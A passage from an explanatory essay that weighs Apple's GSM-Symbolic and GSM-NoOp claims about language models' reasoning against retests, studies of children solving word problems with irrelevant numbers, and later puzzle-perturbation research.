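The testers gave the questions to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, using the paper's prompt format. On the unaudited questions, all three models lost a lot of accuracy, almost exactly as much as in the original paper, according to the testers. On the 117 audited questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

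The GPT-4o result is important because the testers used the August 2024 version, which was current when the paper came out. The newer Claude models also passed, but that could be because models had improved since then. The same version of GPT-4o failed many of the unaudited questions and had almost no trouble with the audited ones, so the difference must come mainly from the questions. The results also show that an extra sentence throws GPT-4o off because of what it says, not merely because it is there.

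The sample is small, but the retest would almost certainly have detected a 30-point drop. With 117 questions and an accuracy of about 95%, the margin of error is roughly 4 points either way, and somewhat more because several questions can come from one template. The retest could therefore have missed a real drop of a few points.

The audit is a bigger worry. The testers also had Claude Opus 4.6 label the statements, and it kept 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5. Their agreement was κ = 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The result held with either model's selection, which helps, but both auditors were language models, and the testers don't report asking people to judge the statements. A model is likely to call a statement "truly irrelevant" when models can easily ignore it, so the audit may have removed some questions that would have exposed a shared weakness.

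The removed examples show that this problem occurs in practice. The reviewed baskets could change the score, but last season's bags are irrelevant to this season's, and the statement about them closely resembles the one about last year's prices that misled o1-preview. The testers also considered it sensible to leave unusually small apricots out of a count, and by that standard the kiwi problem would be ambiguous too.

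The retest makes it very likely that doubtful questions caused much of the drop on its own unaudited set. The same may be true of GSM-NoOp if the two sets are similar, and the main evidence that they are is that scores fell by similar amounts on both. The testers published their audited questions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and called on Apple to release the originals. With those, human readers could settle how many of Apple's statements are ambiguous.

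### Sentences with no connection to the problem

Researchers have used irrelevant sentences to test language systems for years, and some of their tests avoid the ambiguity. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford added a distracting sentence to each passage in a reading-comprehension test, and the average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%.

The closest predecessor of GSM-NoOp is GSM-IC, a 2023 set of GSM8K problems with irrelevant sentences added, which Mirzadeh and colleagues cite. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that take 5, 4 and 4 tickets, so she needs 8 more. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day. This clearly has no effect on the number of tickets, yet sentences like it lowered the scores of models at the time. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped, which fits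 Barak's expectation. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that their own results show a more fundamental problem, because worked examples did not fix it. But the statements they added are also much easier to mistake for part of the problem than the neighbour's bus trip is.

Unrelated text can also cause reasoning models to make errors. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to math problems, such as a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. They reported that the cat remark alone more than doubled a model's chance of a wrong answer. Ambiguity can't explain that, since the remark has no sensible use in a calculation. However, the researchers had searched for sentences that cause errors, first on a cheaper model and then on stronger ones, so the result describes a deliberate attack more than an ordinary stray remark. A doubled error rate can also be a small change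 for a model that is rarely wrong, for instance from 2% to 4%.

Still, ordinary use often involves irrelevant text. The Decoder, in an article on a study where irrelevant information sharply lowered accuracy, advised users to include only what the task needs and warned that long chats accumulate distracting material. Another group of researchers tested a similar effect by putting several math problems into one request and scoring only the last. Accuracy fell in open models of every size they tried, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They attribute the drop to the model's own work on the earlier problems, which remains part of the text it reads while solving the last one.

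## Whether children do better and whether the models reason

### The missing comparison

The idea that a schoolchild would beat the models goes back to a remark by Mirzadeh and colleagues that the scores of a student with real understanding would not vary so much when only the names changed. They did not test this, and it is hard to test, because if a student's scores did vary, one could always reply that the student didn't really understand. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, an earlier version of their critique, also offer no measurements, but they think people do make mistakes when the details of a problem change, for instance by miscopying a number.

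The Los Angeles Times went further, saying that the average grade-school kid gets the kiwi problem right and that the models "consistently got it wrong". On GSM-NoOp as a whole, that is true only of the weaker models, since all four OpenAI models answered more than half of the questions correctly. Mirzadeh and colleagues show wrong answers to the kiwi problem from only two models.

There seem to be no scores on GSM-NoOp from children or adults. Outsiders can't easily collect any, because Apple has not released the questions. But education researchers have been giving children roughly similar problems for more than forty years.

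### How children handle numbers they don't need

Jiménez and Verschaffel, in *Development of Children’s Solutions of Non-Standard Arithmetic Word Problem Solving*, tested 300 pupils at a Spanish school, 50 from each of grades 1 to 6. In one problem, the child had to work out how many crayons Lorena has after she buys 12 and a friend gives her a box with 3 pens and 9 more crayons. An interviewer read the problem aloud to each child, reread it on request and asked for an explanation.

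Overall, 57.3% of the children got the problem right, from about a third in the first two grades to 82% in the sixth. Of the wrong answers, 82.7% came from adding all three numbers, including the number of pens. Arithmetic doesn't explain the errors, since the numbers were small and the researchers ignored slips in calculation. However, this was a single problem, and no child got a version without the pens, so the study can't show how much harder the pens made it.

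Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, tested 444 Dutch pupils in grades 3 to 6 on word problems with and without irrelevant numbers. In one problem, 684 contestants start a cycling race and 248 drop out, and pupils have to work out how many finish. The altered version adds that the contestants come from 10 countries. Average scores were lower with the extra numbers, falling from 48.8% to 45.0% on one-step problems and from 35.6% to 32.2% on two-step problems, but the difference was not statistically significant.

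This is the best evidence for the newspapers' view of children. Hickendorff suggests that Dutch pupils may cope well because their lessons use a wide variety of realistic problems. The extra numbers were also easy to dismiss, as few children would subtract a number of countries from a number of cyclists. In a 1993 study of fifth-graders that Jiménez and Verschaffel summarise, children generally found irrelevant information easier to spot when it was unlike the relevant information. Children who were good at math solved about 95% of such problems, and weaker ones about 65%.

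*Word problems*, a review of the research, concludes that extra information lowers pupils' accuracy because they believe they should use every number. Textbooks give them good reason to believe this. Jiménez and Verschaffel cite an analysis of textbooks from three Spanish publishers, in which at most 3.1% of the addition problems had missing or superfluous information. Mirzadeh and colleagues offered nearly the same explanation for the models, that the problems in their training data contained only the information needed to solve them.

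The best-known experiments of this kind go further and give children problems with no answer. Children are told how many sheep and goats are on a ship, then asked how old the captain is. In one set of results from 1985, with 26 sheep and 10 goats, 88% of children in the first two grades worked out an age, usually 36, compared with 38% in the next two grades. Another researcher found the opposite trend: the share rose from 10% in kindergarten to 60% in fourth grade.

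In *I added the numbers, it's math!*, Molina, Strohmaier and Reiss (2018) gave 48 pupils in Berlin five such problems, mixed in with five normal ones. Pupils tested in a math lesson calculated an answer to 2.87 of the five on average, and those tested in a language lesson to 2.33, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researcher had told the pupils to leave nothing blank. One pupil who heard a problem read out again immediately saw that it made no sense, and said they had just added the numbers because it was math.

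These results come from unanswerable problems, while GSM-NoOp uses answerable ones with a stray detail, so we can infer little from them about how children would score on it. But they show that children who understand a situation will still calculate if they think the test requires it. The March 2026 retest contains a very similar defence of the models.

*Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) reports the closest thing to a human test from AI research. Each student was given one ordinary math problem and one with a hidden trap, with no warning about traps. They got 97.6% of the ordinary problems and 83.8% of the trap problems right, far better than any language model at the time. Spotting a trap is a different task from ignoring an irrelevant detail, but people's accuracy was still about 14 points lower on the trap problems.

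On this evidence, a typical twelve-year-old might well beat Phi-3-mini on GSM-NoOp, but a typical seven-year-old probably wouldn't match o1-preview. No data support the general claim that children do better than the models.

### From wrong answers to no reasoning

Even if every child ignored the small kiwis, it would take several more steps to conclude that the models don't reason. Spelled out, the argument in GSM-Symbolic runs roughly like this:

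1. A solver that reasons will solve every version of a problem that needs the same steps, apart from rare slips.
2. Language models solve some versions and fail others.
3. So their correct answers must come from something else, most likely from matching problems to training examples.
4. What is true of the 25 models in the study is true of current language models in general.

The models' inconsistency is real, at least for the smaller ones, but people also fail the standard the models are being held to. In one problem, Bruce lives 17 kilometres from school and Alice lives 8, and pupils have to work out how far apart they live. The answer could be anything from 9 to 25 kilometres, depending on the directions of their homes from the school. In a 1994 study that Jiménez and Verschaffel describe, about 5% of pupils in the upper elementary grades pointed out that there was more than one answer.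 Most of the others just added or subtracted. Trainee teachers given similar problems took the real situation into account in only half of their answers.

Hickendorff describes how experienced pupils may do this by taking a word like "distributed" as a cue for division and then dividing the numbers in the problem. If a language model did that, Mirzadeh and colleagues would call it pattern matching. Yet few people would deny that these pupils and their future teachers can reason. It is more natural to say that they often use a shortcut because it nearly always works at school.

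The requirement that the goal be "novel" causes a similar problem. A pupil on the tenth percentage question of a worksheet is repeating familiar steps, and by that definition isn't reasoning. That may be acceptable, since the work is routine, but it would make grade-school word problems a poor test of anyone's reasoning. Failing to find reasoning there would be weak evidence about whether a model could reason about something new.

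Mirzadeh and colleagues could answer that we have other evidence that people reason. The Berlin pupil understood the problem as soon as someone reread it, whereas Llama3-8B and Phi-3 did no better after seeing eight worked examples that ignored the irrelevant statement. That difference counts against those two models, but lower scores alone still don't show that a model isn't reasoning, and Ivanova and colleagues also reject that inference.

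### One study and all language models

Marcus thought the results applied well beyond the models in the study. He grouped them with o1's failures on longer planning problems, errors in multiplying large numbers and illegal moves in chess, and argued that the failures were "too broad and systematic" to dismiss one by one. He thinks they confirm his argument since 1998 that standard neural networks can't reliably extrapolate beyond their training examples. François Chollet also saw a general limit. The Decoder reported him as saying that the view of language models as incapable of logic had been "extremely heretic" in early 2023 and was becoming "self-evident conventional wisdom".

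Marcus's list is better evidence of a general limit than GSM-Symbolic alone, because one badly worded test can't explain failures at chess. But some of his evidence is about reliability rather than reasoning. He compares the models' multiplication with a calculator's. A calculator is always right, but it doesn't reason about word problems, and most people would also make mistakes multiplying very large numbers in their heads.

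Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same scores. In *Import AI 387*, he agreed that small models were overfitting, or fitting their training examples too closely to handle new ones. But the larger models' scores varied less and dropped less, and he took this as a sign that the largest "may really exhibit some crude reasoning".

The smaller variation is weak evidence for this, because any model's scores vary less as they approach 100%. The averages are better evidence, since o1-preview still got 94.0% right with two extra clauses in every problem. Clark's reading also points to a weakness in the sample. The study's 21 open models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and the four OpenAI models did best on the hardest tests. Generalising from the small models to all models is risky when the strongest ones in the same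 study behaved so differently.

In June 2025, four of the GSM-Symbolic researchers (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh, Bengio and Farajtabar) and two Apple colleagues published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle of adjustable complexity and found that accuracy collapsed completely beyond a certain point. The main reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that some of the puzzles had no solution and that limits on response length might have cut some answers short. The reply began as a joke, but Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, consider some of its objections legitimate. In their own tests, they also saw accuracy fall as tasks became more tedious. When o1 had to pick which of four sets of true-or-false values made a logical formula true, its accuracy fell from 100% on the simplest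 formulas to 35% on the most deeply nested, where guessing would get 25%. They suspect that small errors accumulate. Whether or not it is reasoning, a solver that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

### The prediction about scaling

Farajtabar predicted in 2024 that more data, bigger models and more computing power would not fundamentally solve the problem. Since then, AI systems have gone far beyond grade-school math. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, July 2026) reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores for their systems on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores, according to *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (NDTV, July 2026).

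Then, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

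Claude's proof is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't reason, as GSM-Symbolic defines reasoning. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the goal was novel, and a Lean proof is strictly formal and contains only logical steps. Someone could still object that Claude only recombined steps from its training data, but a great deal of human mathematics also recombines known steps.

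But Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, according to a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), so the proof is not the work of a model alone. Also, because a proof checker catches mistakes, a system can make any number of bad attempts before it reaches a correct proof, whereas a model in Apple's tests got one attempt at each question. Marcus might claim some credit, since a language model paired with a proof checker is fairly close to the combination of neural networks and symbols that he recommended.

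It is unclear how much of these gains came from scaling, because training methods changed too. Reasoning models were still new when Farajtabar made the prediction. The GSM-NoOp scores suggest that both size and training help. GPT-4o scored 9 points higher than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and o1-preview, which had the new training, scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, so the comparison is rough. AbstRaL gives clearer evidence that training helps, because it made small models handle new names and numbers better without making them bigger.

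The narrow prediction, that scaling alone would not be enough, could still be right. A fair test would need models that differ only in scale. Even then, scaling and reasoning methods overlap, because reasoning models use more computing power for each answer, and Farajtabar had listed computing power among the things that wouldn't help. The broader claim in the Los Angeles Times headline, that AI bots "possibly never will" think, now looks much weaker.

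### Hard problems and easy ones

Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that a model that can prove a famous conjecture might still get the kiwi problem wrong. People who are good at one kind of problem are often good at similar ones, so we'd expect an Olympiad medallist to handle grade-school arithmetic. Mitchell argues that we can't expect this of AI systems, which do very well on some problems and fail unexpectedly on others like them. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

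This is a good reply because it accepts the mathematical achievements and denies only that they settle the matter. But Mitchell's grade-school example, the kiwi problem, is weak, because the 2026 retest found that most of the accuracy loss on similar questions disappeared once the added statements were clearly irrelevant.

Malek and colleagues provide better evidence. They took 97 well-known puzzles and edited each one slightly to make the answer obvious. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver has to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some work. The simplified version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them end up maroon.

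Every model did worse on the simplified versions. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, o1 from 86.7% to 59.8%, and o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, from 87.6% to 74.2%. The models often reused parts of the original solution. In 22 of its 97 answers, o1 gave almost exactly the solution to the original puzzle and got the simplified version wrong.

To check whether the models could handle the logic at all, the researchers moved 64 of the simplified puzzles to new settings. The chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. These are the scores on that subset, in per cent:

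| Model | Original puzzle | Simplified | Simplified, new setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better when the puzzle no longer resembled the famous one. This is more direct evidence of pattern matching than anything in GSM-Symbolic, because the logic stays the same and only the resemblance changes. It also shows that the models could often do the reasoning, and that familiar text led them to wrong answers. But o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the new versions, which the researchers then checked, and models may find model-written text easier to follow. There are also no human scores for comparison,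 and people who know a famous puzzle may misread an altered one too.

Reasoning training didn't reliably help. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did much worse on the simplified puzzles than plain Gemini 2.0 Flash, although o1 did better than GPT-4o.

Models do something similar in harder mathematics. For *MATH-Perturb*, researchers changed 279 difficult problems so that the original method no longer worked. The accuracy of o1-mini fell by 16.5 points and that of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by 12.9, and the models sometimes applied the old method anyway. Some of that drop could be because the new problems were harder, but that explanation doesn't work for the chameleons, where the new problem is easier.

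These scores don't show whether the models of late 2026 still fail such puzzles. The newest models in the table date from the first half of 2025, and one of them, o3, already did no worse on the simplified puzzles in that subset. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, Claude Opus 4.6 lost at most 2 points when clearly irrelevant statements were added, but those questions didn't imitate famous puzzles. A high score on the simplified puzzles today would be hard to interpret, because Malek and colleagues put them online in 2025 and newer models may have been trained on them.
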